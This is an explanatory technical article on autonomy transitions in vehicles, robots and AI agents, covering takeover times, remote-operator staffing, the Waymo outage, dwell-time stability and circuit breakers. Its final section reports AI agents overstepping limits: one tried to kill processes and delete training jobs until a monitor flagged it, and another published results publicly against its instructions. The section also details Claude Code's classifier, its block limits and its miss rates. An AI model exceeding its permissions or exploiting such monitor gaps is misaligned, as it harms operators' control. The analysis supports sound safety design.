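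## Notifying a human and allowing time to respond

A person who could intervene still has to learn that something has changed and what to do about it. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used a driving simulator in which the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. That may be enough for a driver who can see a crash ahead, but a remote operator who has never seen the street needs much more information.

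### What the message has to convey

A complete notification answers six questions. The delivery robot could answer them like this when fog arrives:

| Question | Message to the remote operator | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Crossing roads without approval is now off | The operator assumes the robot will carry on with its delivery |
| Why? | Visibility is 62 m and the limit is 75 m (with a camera image) | The operator can't tell fog from a dirty lens |
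| What is the system doing now? | Moving at 0.5 m/s to a parking place on the building side | The operator sends a conflicting command |
| What must the person do? | Check that the robot will not block a door or ramp | The operator watches and does nothing |
| By when? | Within 60 seconds | The operator deals with an easier request first |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The robot stays parked and a supervisor gets the alert | The operator guesses how urgent the request is |

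A driver with ten seconds to respond can't read six lines of text. The manufacturer can teach drivers in advance what happens if they don't respond, so the alert can be limited to sound, vibration and one short instruction. The car can explain the reason for the alert once the driver is looking at the road.

The message must also make clear whether it informs the person, asks for a decision or hands over control.

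| Purpose | What the person does | What the system does until then | Default without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Takes note and perhaps plans ahead | Continues within its reduced authority | Carries on |
| Ask for a decision | Answers a specific question | Keeps control and waits where waiting is safe | Takes the most cautious option available |
| Hand over control | Steers, flies or drives | Keeps control until the person has taken it | Performs the fallback |

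A dashboard message such as "lane keeping unavailable" is dangerous if the driver doesn't realize it means that nobody is steering. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, separates asking a human for a decision from handing over control. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), its remote assistance staff advise the cars but don't drive them, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

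### How long drivers take

Handing control to a person demands the most of them, and researchers have measured this mainly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. *Takeover time* was the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers were slowest in an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

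The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with both hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
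| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers who have time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first row doesn't mean that extra time makes them less able to respond, and a short takeover time may be a sign of an emergency. A message showing where the hazard was didn't make drivers respond faster, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it might still help them respond better.

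Most of these experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and the table shows that practice alone can make them a second faster. A driver who hasn't had a request for months may therefore be slower than the averages suggest. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns of the same problem in its simulator experiments, where some participants could roughly predict when the request would come.

Response times vary much more when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to read a newspaper or monitor the system during simulated motorway driving, and to take control when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Eriksson and Stanton warn against basing routine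 handovers on emergency experiments, because a short deadline can make drivers swerve or brake harshly when they don't need to hurry.

Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how much time drivers need after taking over. Their 57 participants drove at 100 km/h and were asked to take over seven seconds (194 m) before reaching a crashed vehicle. In denser traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. Drivers did best when they had five to six seconds left after their first conscious input. A driver who takes three seconds to respond would therefore need eight to nine seconds in total.

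This five-to-six-second figure should be treated with some caution. Every driver had seven seconds, so only those who responded within one to two seconds had that much time left. They may have done better because they were more alert or skilled, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the extra time. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but say this still needs testing on real roads.

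Some cars give far less warning than any of these studies recommend. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two cars issued the takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. That is too late for a handover, because the average driver wouldn't respond until about two seconds after the car had left the lane.

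### Why the mean is the wrong deadline

A few drivers take much longer than the rest to take control, so the mean takeover time is a poor guide to how many will be late. For example, if takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, they have a long tail of slow responses.

| Deadline | Drivers who miss it |
|---|---|
| 3 s (the mean) | 38% |
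| 7 s | 4.5% |
| 10 s | 1.1% |
| 15 s | 0.16% |

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would predict that only 0.02% of drivers miss a ten-second deadline, which is about 50 times too low. Designers should therefore measure slow responses directly instead of estimating them from an average.

The proportion of drivers a designer can allow to respond late depends on what happens when they do. A rate of 1.1% may be acceptable if the car then stops itself safely, as UN Regulation No. 157 requires after a wait of at least ten seconds, but not if a late response means a collision.

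Published averages can also hide the most dangerous cases because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they leave out participants who never responded. If two of 100 drivers are asleep and never respond, the average covers only the other 98. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extremely rare delays.

Other research doesn't provide a universal deadline either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The studies tested different people and situations, and defined a good takeover differently.

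Giving everyone a very long deadline would cause other problems. A driver who sees no reason for a request may treat it as a false alarm, and frequent needless requests can lead people to stop using the system. For a planned exit, the car can give an early notice that requires no immediate action, then a second message when the driver must take over.

### Hands on the wheel

A system also needs to confirm that the driver has really taken over. Liang and colleagues' review distinguishes the first physical sign, such as hands on the wheel, from the first conscious control of the car. Two studies in the review found that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations. This suggests that the movement is largely a reflex, since drivers who had to understand the road first should take longer on a busy one.

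Researchers often count the driver's first conscious input as the moment the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal is pressed more than 10% of the way. These are better signs, but a startled driver could also jerk the wheel that far.

On real roads, danger can increase after control passes to the driver. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined recordings from Level 2 cars, which steer and control their speed but require constant supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. *Time to collision* is the time until the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was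 lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

This doesn't show that the system would have done better, because drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many had begun to brake or steer before the system switched off. Someone who has been watching a film is likely to need even more support. The car should therefore keep checking for a collision after the handover, as Wang and Zhou also suggest.

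*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* divides the takeover into reacting, gripping the controls and stabilising the car, and compares the total time with the time until the car comes within the minimum safe distance of the hazard. At 100 km/h, a car 200 m from an obstacle that must stay 40 m away has 160/27.8 = 5.8 seconds. If the driver needs two seconds to react, one to grip the wheel and four to stabilise the car, the handover takes seven seconds, which is too long. The system then strengthens its warning and starts braking or another protective manoeuvre without waiting for the deadline to pass.

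Remote operators can also respond by reflex. Clicking "OK" is little better evidence of attention than putting a hand on the wheel. A question such as "Which side of the van is clear?" at least requires the operator to look at the image.

### How many remote staff a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request for help every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The fleet then sends 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes, so 500/60 = 8.3 people are busy on average.

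Eight people would keep falling behind, because they can answer only 480 requests an hour. Even nine would often keep vehicles waiting, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. The table assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies widely around an average of one minute (an exponential distribution).

| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
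|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 s |
| 10 | 49% | 18 s |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s |
| 14 | 5% | 0.6 s |

Twelve people would be reasonable for a normal day. But these figures hold only if one vehicle's request doesn't make another's more likely. If a flood or power cut makes every vehicle send requests 20 times as often, the fleet sends 10,000 an hour, which would keep about 167 people busy.

If only 12 people are on duty and each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, about three-quarters of the fleet will be standing still within ten minutes. The queue grows until only about 72 vehicles are still moving, because together they send 12 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. By then, a vehicle that sends a new request waits more than an hour for an answer.

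Paying more than 150 extra people to wait for a rare emergency would be expensive, so it is usually better to reduce the number of requests. If 500 vehicles send the same request for the same reason, one person should be able to answer all of them at once, provided each vehicle still checks its own surroundings.

Outsiders can't tell whether real fleets have enough staff to answer requests. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). If each request took a minute, they could answer at most 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. Whether that is enough depends on how often vehicles request help, which none of the seven companies that US Senator Markey questioned disclosed, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

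### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in stages.

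Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long each took. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer, 70 people with no other work could have finished in 1 hour 40 minutes. So the requests probably came in a short burst, took much longer than a minute, or ran into some other problem.

A failed connection may have been one such obstacle. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cellular network also failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over, but in 63 reported cases a car stopped in an intersection to await human commands, and some allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo told the hearing that its system had been overwhelmed. The power cut could have caused both the overload and the lost contact, by increasing the number of requests from the cars and disabling the network that carried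 the replies.

Waymo announced that it would give its cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", work with the city to improve its emergency plans, and expand its training for firefighters and other first responders. Because the first change should reduce the number of requests, it is likely to help more than a modest increase in staff. But it also gives the cars more authority in unusual conditions, so Waymo would need evidence that they can cross safely without confirmation.

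The changes deal mainly with this type of emergency. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for backup remote operations during catastrophic failures, and Koopman wants proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Requests for remote help may have played no part, but a single event again stopped many cars at once. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

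### Acknowledgement and escalation

During the outage, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that she answered his first messages with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 p.m. and had said they would tell him. The mayor therefore waited at least 84 minutes longer than necessary for this news.

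A thumbs-up can mean "I have seen this", "I will deal with it" or "it is done". A notification system should record these separately:

- *Delivered*: the message has reached the person's device.
- *Seen*: the person has opened it.
- *Accepted*: a named person has taken responsibility.
- *Completed*: the system or another observer has confirmed the result.

The timer that alerts a second person should stop only when an operator accepts the alert, and a new timer should then run until the operator has finished handling it. Otherwise, an operator could open an alert, get distracted and leave everyone else believing that someone is handling it.

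The second person should have a separate queue and, if possible, a separate connection, so that a single network failure doesn't cut off both people. But escalation can't solve an overload. With 167 requests a minute and 12 operators, about 155 would go to supervisors every minute. The system should instead rank requests by danger, so that a car blocking a fire engine comes before one waiting at the kerb.

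Only one person should have authority over the vehicle at a time. When a supervisor accepts a request, the first operator should lose the ability to send commands, or the vehicle could receive conflicting commands. In a private car there is often nobody else to alert, so the car strengthens its warning instead. Regulation No. 157 requires it to do so within four seconds.

Public officials must also be able to alert the operator. San Francisco officials had difficulty reaching Waymo during the outage, and CBS News reports that they made contact only after the mayor called personally. An operator needs an emergency number with enough staff to answer it even when its other lines are busy.

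### When no answer arrives

A vehicle that gets no reply can't determine whether the operator is busy, the message was lost or the reply is still on its way. Its default action must therefore work without the connection, and it must never treat silence as permission to do something riskier.

Where a vehicle requests confirmation matters as much as how long it waits for a response. A robotaxi should send the request before it enters an intersection, early enough to turn off or park if no one responds. If it has already entered, it should by default clear the intersection once its sensors show a clear path. The transport researcher Billy Riggs told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, and blamed the regulatory requirement to have one. A rule can require a connection for normal service and also require a default that works without it.

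Late answers are also dangerous. If an operator replies "go" based on an image that is two seconds old, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 28 m since it was taken. Senator Markey's office found that acceptable delays varied between the seven companies, which indicates each sets its own limit. All seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

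Each answer should therefore apply to one question, include the time of the image it was based on, and expire after a fixed period. The vehicle should check its surroundings again before acting on the answer. If the vehicle has already begun to pull over when the connection returns, an old "go" must not cancel the manoeuvre.

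## Criteria for returning to the higher level of autonomy

When fog thins or a radio link returns, the trigger no longer holds, but this means only that one measured quantity is back within its limit. The higher level of autonomy also depends on many other conditions, some of which may have changed while the system was waiting.

### Five questions behind one good reading

Suppose the delivery robot has been parked in fog for 40 minutes and now measures 105 m of visibility. The recovery criterion for letting it cross roads without approval again has to cover five separate questions.

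| Question | Why 105 m doesn't settle it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cause gone? | The robot may be looking through a brief gap in the fog | Five minutes of readings above 100 m |
| Does the equipment pass its checks? | Damp may have damaged a camera, and the battery has been draining | A new self-test of everything a crossing requires |
| Is the system's picture of the world current? | Its stored positions of cars and people are 40 minutes old | The robot deletes old tracks and commands and observes the street afresh |
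| Is the person ready for the change? | The operator may be about to steer the robot by hand | The operator gives up control, and the display shows who has it |
| Is the cause understood? | Another robot in the same street may have measured 300 m throughout | A weather report or a second sensor that confirms the fog |

All five answers have to be valid at the same moment, so a self-test from half an hour ago doesn't count.

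The fourth question matters because a driver who wrongly believes that the car has resumed steering will let go of the wheel. The system should therefore signal a failed attempt to resume as clearly as a successful one. This is easy to overlook because a return to autonomy seems to relieve the person of work.

Waiting doesn't resolve the fifth question. If the other robot did measure 300 m, the first robot's visibility estimator was probably faulty. Its recovery doesn't show that it is now reliable, because a fault that disappears without a repair can also come back on its own.

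### Hysteresis

A comparison with the original threshold is not enough to answer even the first question. Suppose visibility hovers around 60 m and the robot changes mode on single readings.

| Rule | 62 m | 58 m | 61 m | 59 m | 63 m | 57 m | Mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 60 m | full | reduced | full | reduced | full | reduced | 5 |
| Leave below 60 m, return at 70 m | full | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | 1 |

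The gap between the two thresholds must be wider than the fluctuations it is meant to absorb. These readings vary by 6 m, so a 10 m gap is enough, but it would be too narrow if the estimator's error alone could reach 6 m in either direction.

A persistence rule cannot replace hysteresis, because patchy fog like this might never trigger the rule. When the readings are ambiguous, a persistence rule leaves the robot in whichever mode it was already in, rather than keeping it in the reduced mode as hysteresis does.

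Hysteresis also means that the current reading alone does not determine the mode. With the robot's thresholds of 75 m and 100 m, two identical robots in 85 m of visibility may behave differently because visibility fell below 75 m for one of them ten minutes earlier. The operator's display should show the reason for the difference so that neither robot appears faulty. Designers should also compare the return threshold with local weather records, since a robot in a town where winter visibility seldom exceeds 100 m may stay parked for days.

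### Minimum and average dwell time

A *minimum dwell time* limits switching directly by requiring a certain time between changes. For autonomy, it should normally apply only to the reduced mode. If it also applied to the higher level, a robot that had just resumed would have to keep crossing roads for the rest of the period even if the fog came straight back. Hespanha and Morse (1999) describe a similar danger in control theory in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. If a supervisor must leave each controller in charge for a fixed time, the state of a nonlinear system can grow without limit before the next switch is allowed.

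Their alternative is the *average dwell time*, which permits occasional quick changes as long as switching is slow overall. In any interval of *T* seconds, the number of switches may not exceed

*N*₀ + *T*/*τ*

where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀, the *chatter bound*, allows for short bursts. With *τ* = 10 seconds and *N*₀ = 3, the system may switch at most nine times in any minute and three times in any single second.

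### How two stable controllers can be unstable together

Rapid switching annoys operators and wears out motors. It can also make a moving machine unstable, even if each of its controllers is stable alone. Let *x* be a vehicle's distance from its path and *y* its heading error, in suitable units, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be their rates of change per second. Two controllers produce the following motion:

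Controller A: *x*′ = −0.25*x* + 2*y*, *y*′ = −0.5*x* − 0.25*y*

Controller B: *x*′ = −0.25*x* + 0.5*y*, *y*′ = −2*x* − 0.25*y*

Under either controller alone, the errors oscillate and die away, but the combined error √(*x*² + *y*²) grows during part of each oscillation. If the vehicle starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 under controller B, the combined error grows from 1 to 1.35 in 1.57 seconds, a quarter of an oscillation, then falls to 0.46 in the next quarter. But if controller A takes over after the first quarter, the error rises by another 35%, to 1.82. Switching every 1.57 seconds makes the error grow in every interval, so after ten switches it is 20 times its original size, whereas either controller alone would have reduced it to 2% of its original size in the same time.

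A test could easily miss this instability, because switching between the same two controllers every 0.5 seconds or every 2.5 seconds is stable. Testing every regular interval wouldn't be enough either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a four-mode system that settles down under every repeating pattern of switches, although no single rate of convergence holds for all possible patterns. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues survey the mathematics in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* and note that well-chosen switching can also sometimes stabilize systems that are individually unstable.

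### The condition ln(*μ*)/*λ*

Engineers can rule out this instability by proving that the system switches slowly enough. For each controller they find a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure *V* of the total error that shrinks whenever that controller is in charge. For the example, suitable measures are

*V*_A = *x*² + 4*y*² and *V*_B = 4*x*² + *y*²

Two numbers then determine the safe switching rate:

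- *λ* is the rate at which *V* shrinks. Both measures here shrink at 0.5 per second, so after *t* seconds a fraction e^(−0.5*t*) is left.
- *μ* is the largest factor by which the value can jump when the calculation changes from one measure to the other. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, *V*_A is 1 and *V*_B is 4. No other state gives a larger ratio in either direction, so *μ* = 4.

Each switch can multiply *V* by 4 at most, and *τ* seconds without a switch multiply it by e^(−0.5*τ*). The shrinkage wins if 4e^(−0.5*τ*) is less than 1, which means

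*τ* > ln(*μ*)/*λ* = 1.386/0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds

Hafstein and Tanwani (2023), in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, state the condition in this form for the average dwell time of linear systems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the stable 2.5-second pattern shows. The bound also depends on the choice of measures, so they developed a computer search for measures that shorten it. Because *V* contains squared errors, it shrinks at twice the rate of the errors. An engineer could easily use the errors' rate of 0.25 by mistake and require 5.5 seconds.

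The condition guarantees that the error eventually disappears, but the error may grow first. With a chatter bound of 3, a burst of switches could multiply *V* by up to 4³ = 64 before it shrank again. A robot that must stay within 1 m of its path therefore also needs a check that it is still in the recoverable set. A designer also shouldn't reuse a minimum dwell time as an average dwell time, because the same value may not guarantee stability. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

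Hysteresis can produce a sufficient average dwell time without a clock. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that gives each of *m* controllers a running error score and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest score. If past errors fade from the scores at a rate *r*, the average dwell time is at least ln(1 + *h*)/(*rm*). With two controllers, *r* = 0.1 per second and *h* = 1, that is about 3.5 seconds. The result holds even with noise and disturbances, which usually prevent the switching from stopping. A lower *r* lengthens the dwell time but makes the supervisor slower to respond to real changes in conditions.

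If a single measure *V* shrinks under every controller, *μ* is 1, so its logarithm is zero and no waiting time is necessary. Jäger and colleagues use this argument for their pavement robot, which returns to the unverified controller when *V* falls below a set fraction of its limit, with no fixed dwell time. In simulation, the choice between fractions of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference. However, the argument only applies to controllers known to reduce *V*, and the unverified controller isn't one of them, so safety after the return depends on the rule for switching away again.

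The discussion above applies to moving machines. A parked robot can't become unstable, and the five-minute period in its recovery criterion is based on how fog behaves.

### Automatic return, authorization or a latch

The system can return to the higher level by itself, wait for a person to authorize the return, or stay latched at the lower level until somebody has investigated. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong return could do and how well people understand what caused the reduction in autonomy.

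| | Cause known and measurable | Cause unknown, or monitor suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong return does little harm | Automatic return with hysteresis | Automatic trials, with a limit on their number |
| A wrong return could seriously injure someone | Return after human authorization | Latch until an investigation is complete |

SOTER's drone belongs in the top left cell, because its decision module can take control away again at the next check. The robot in ordinary fog belongs in the bottom left. If its visibility estimate conflicts with a second robot's, the robot moves to the bottom right, where any vehicle that may have hit a person also belongs. The same trigger can therefore need different recovery criteria, depending on what other information the system has.

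Requiring a person to authorize the return adds little but delay unless that person has evidence independent of the monitor. The person who releases a latch should also be able to judge the investigation, which usually rules out the operator on shift. However, anyone who sees a danger should be able to lower the level of autonomy.

A latch also has to persist through a restart. The example code in *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article about a protective mechanism for software, always starts a new breaker in its normal state, so restarting the program would clear the fault record without anyone deciding to. UN Regulation No. 157 deliberately accepts an engine restart as a reset, but for a serious fault the system should store the latch in permanent memory.

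When engineers cannot find the cause of a failure, they can replace every suspect part or return the system to a restricted domain where the same failure would be harmless. Either is better than closing the investigation with "no fault found" and restoring full autonomy.

### Staged return and the circuit breaker

Between staying stopped and resuming completely, a system can try a small part of its work first. Software engineers do this with the *circuit breaker pattern*. When a remote service fails, programs that keep calling it can use up their own resources while they wait, and the failure spreads. A circuit breaker between the program and the service has three states, named after the electrical device:

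- *Closed*: calls pass through, and the breaker counts failures.
- *Open*: the breaker rejects every call at once without contacting the service.
- *Half-open*: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through.

In the article's example, five failures open the breaker. After a tenth of a second it becomes half-open. One successful call then closes it, while a failure restarts the wait. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* requires a specified number of consecutive successes before the breaker closes, and any failure opens it again immediately. In SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation of a software library, a set number of trial calls must all succeed.

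The difference matters when a service has only partly recovered. Suppose it still fails half of all calls. Under the single-trial rule, the breaker has an even chance of closing at the first attempt. If it closes, the failure count resets to zero, and the breaker reopens only after five failures in a row. That takes 62 calls on average, about half of which fail. A probation period in which a single failure reopens the breaker would help.

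A failed trial call wastes a fraction of a second, but a failed trial crossing could kill a motorcyclist or someone standing next to the robot on the kerb. A robot therefore needs trials in which failure is harmless. It could first wait at the kerb and report when it would cross, while an operator checks its reports against the camera image. It could then cross with approval each time before it is allowed to cross alone. Each stage has to use the ability that was lost, because an hour of faultless driving along the pavement doesn't test whether the robot can detect a car 60 m away.

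A successful trial also doesn't mean anyone has repaired the fault. Microsoft notes that recovery happens outside the circuit breaker, for instance when someone restarts a component or fixes a network connection.

### How many successes are enough

If trials are independent and all succeed, the number of trials limits how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
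|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten successful crossings are therefore very weak evidence that the robot is safe enough to cross alone. Supervising 2,995 crossings after every foggy morning is impractical, so the evidence for full autonomy must come mainly from testing before deployment. The trials only need to show that the robot is back in the condition that engineers tested.

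The number of successful trials needed to show that a repair worked depends on how often the unrepaired fault causes a failure. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that the repair worked. If the unrepaired fault would make half of all trials fail, five successes reduce the probability that it is still there to 3%. If it would make only one trial in 100 fail, reaching 3% takes 345 successes. Engineers who understand the cause can recreate the conditions that provoke the fault, for example by spraying water on a camera that failed in the rain, and then a handful of trials may be enough.

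Allowing repeated attempts weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A system that fails half its trials has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five trials in a round. If it may try again after every failed round, it will more likely than not pass within 22 rounds. The specification should therefore limit the number of rounds and latch the system at the lower level of autonomy when they run out.

### Pressure to restore service early

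The owner of a stopped system can calculate the hourly cost of downtime, but nobody can identify an accident that a longer stop prevented. Frequent false transitions add to the pressure to resume early, because an operator who always presses "resume" immediately is usually right. The best remedy is a more accurate monitor. Otherwise, the checks before a reset have to be quick enough that people will carry them out.

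A rough calculation can show whether more testing is worth the delay. Suppose a stopped fleet loses £10,000 an hour, there is a 5% chance that the fault remains, and an undetected fault would certainly cause one accident, doing £5 million of harm. If six more hours of tests would find a remaining fault 80% of the time, they cost £60,000 and prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × £5 million = £200,000 of expected harm. The result is sensitive to the 5% estimate, which is also the figure that a manager eager to restart the fleet is most likely to argue down.

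This is easier to resist if the recovery criteria, and who may waive them, are decided before the first stop. The person with that authority shouldn't also be responsible for the fleet's revenue. A waiver should record the unmet criterion, the reason and an expiry date. Managers who can't wait for full autonomy can often restore a lower stage instead, such as deliveries on routes without road crossings, which recovers some income without relying on the ability in doubt.

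## Specifications for AI software agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. It works through a task one action at a time, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. A coding agent, for example, might read a bug report, change the software, run the tests and publish the new version. Unlike a car at 130 km/h, an agent can usually wait while something checks its next action. But its end state is harder to define, because stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started.

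### What continues after the agent stops

Suppose an agent is converting a shop's 100,000 customer records to a new format, and a trigger stops it after 40,000. The shop's old software can't read the converted records, and the new version can't read the rest. Stopping immediately leaves the shop without software that can read all its records, just as it would leave the delivery robot in the middle of a road.

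The agent may also have started other programs, scheduled a job for the night or delegated work to a second agent. Pausing the model stops none of these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 computing units and queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A monitor flagged the commands before they ran. If it had flagged them only after the deletions were queued, someone would have had to cancel the deletions separately.

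Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one by a competitor's model. This did little harm, but a leaked password could have spread in the same way.

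A specification for an agent has to state which actions to finish, which to undo, and which need approval beforehand because nobody can undo them.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

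| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | The whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works, and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Can approve or reject |
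| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

The autonomy level is a design decision, so the same model with the same tools can work at any level. The essay also separates autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A transition can lower an agent's autonomy by requiring approval, or its agency by suspending its passwords and access keys.

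A condition-triggered transition changes the user's role mid-task, so the controls for the new role must already exist. At level 5, the user is an observer with only an off switch, so the agent's designer has to build an approval screen before a trigger can make the user an approver. The user also needs time to catch up. Someone who hasn't looked at the agent's work for three hours can't immediately take over half of it, but can probably answer one specific question about it.

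### What makes Claude Code ask a person again

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, in Manual mode it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In *auto mode*, the standard starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead, except for most file edits in the working directory. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

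The documentation in effect contains an escalation table:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks one action | The action doesn't run. Claude receives the reason and can try another approach, and the user can approve the action from a list |
| The classifier blocks 3 times in a row or 20 times in total | Auto mode pauses and the user gets a prompt. Approving the action resumes auto mode |
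| The server that reviews actions returns no verdict | The action doesn't run. After ten such responses in a row, Claude Code can stop the agent's current turn |
| Repeated blocks reach either limit in a run with nobody to ask | The action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working |

Users can't change the limits of 3 and 20. The behavior in the last row has changed since *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, said that Claude Code ended such runs. Blocked actions stay blocked, but reaching the limit no longer reduces the agent's autonomy. Anyone who leaves an agent running overnight should add a limit that stops it.

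The recovery criterion is a single approval, which shows that the user accepts one action but not that anyone knows why the classifier blocked the others. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. A quick return to autonomy is reasonable in that case, but the same criterion applies when the agent has misunderstood its task.

Users can also set a latch in plain words, such as "wait until I review before deploying". It stays in place until the user lifts it in a later message, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. However, the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the latch can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. To guarantee that the action stays blocked, the documentation recommends a stored rule that denies it.

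A user who switches Claude Code from auto mode to Manual mode to be careful could end up with less review of some commands. Some users have given Claude Code standing permission to run almost any command. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions, and switching to another mode restores them.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic has published two sets of error rates. The engineering post tested an older classifier model, while the August 2026 article reports later tests.

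| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions (older model) | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (older model) | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data (older model) | Missed 5.7% |
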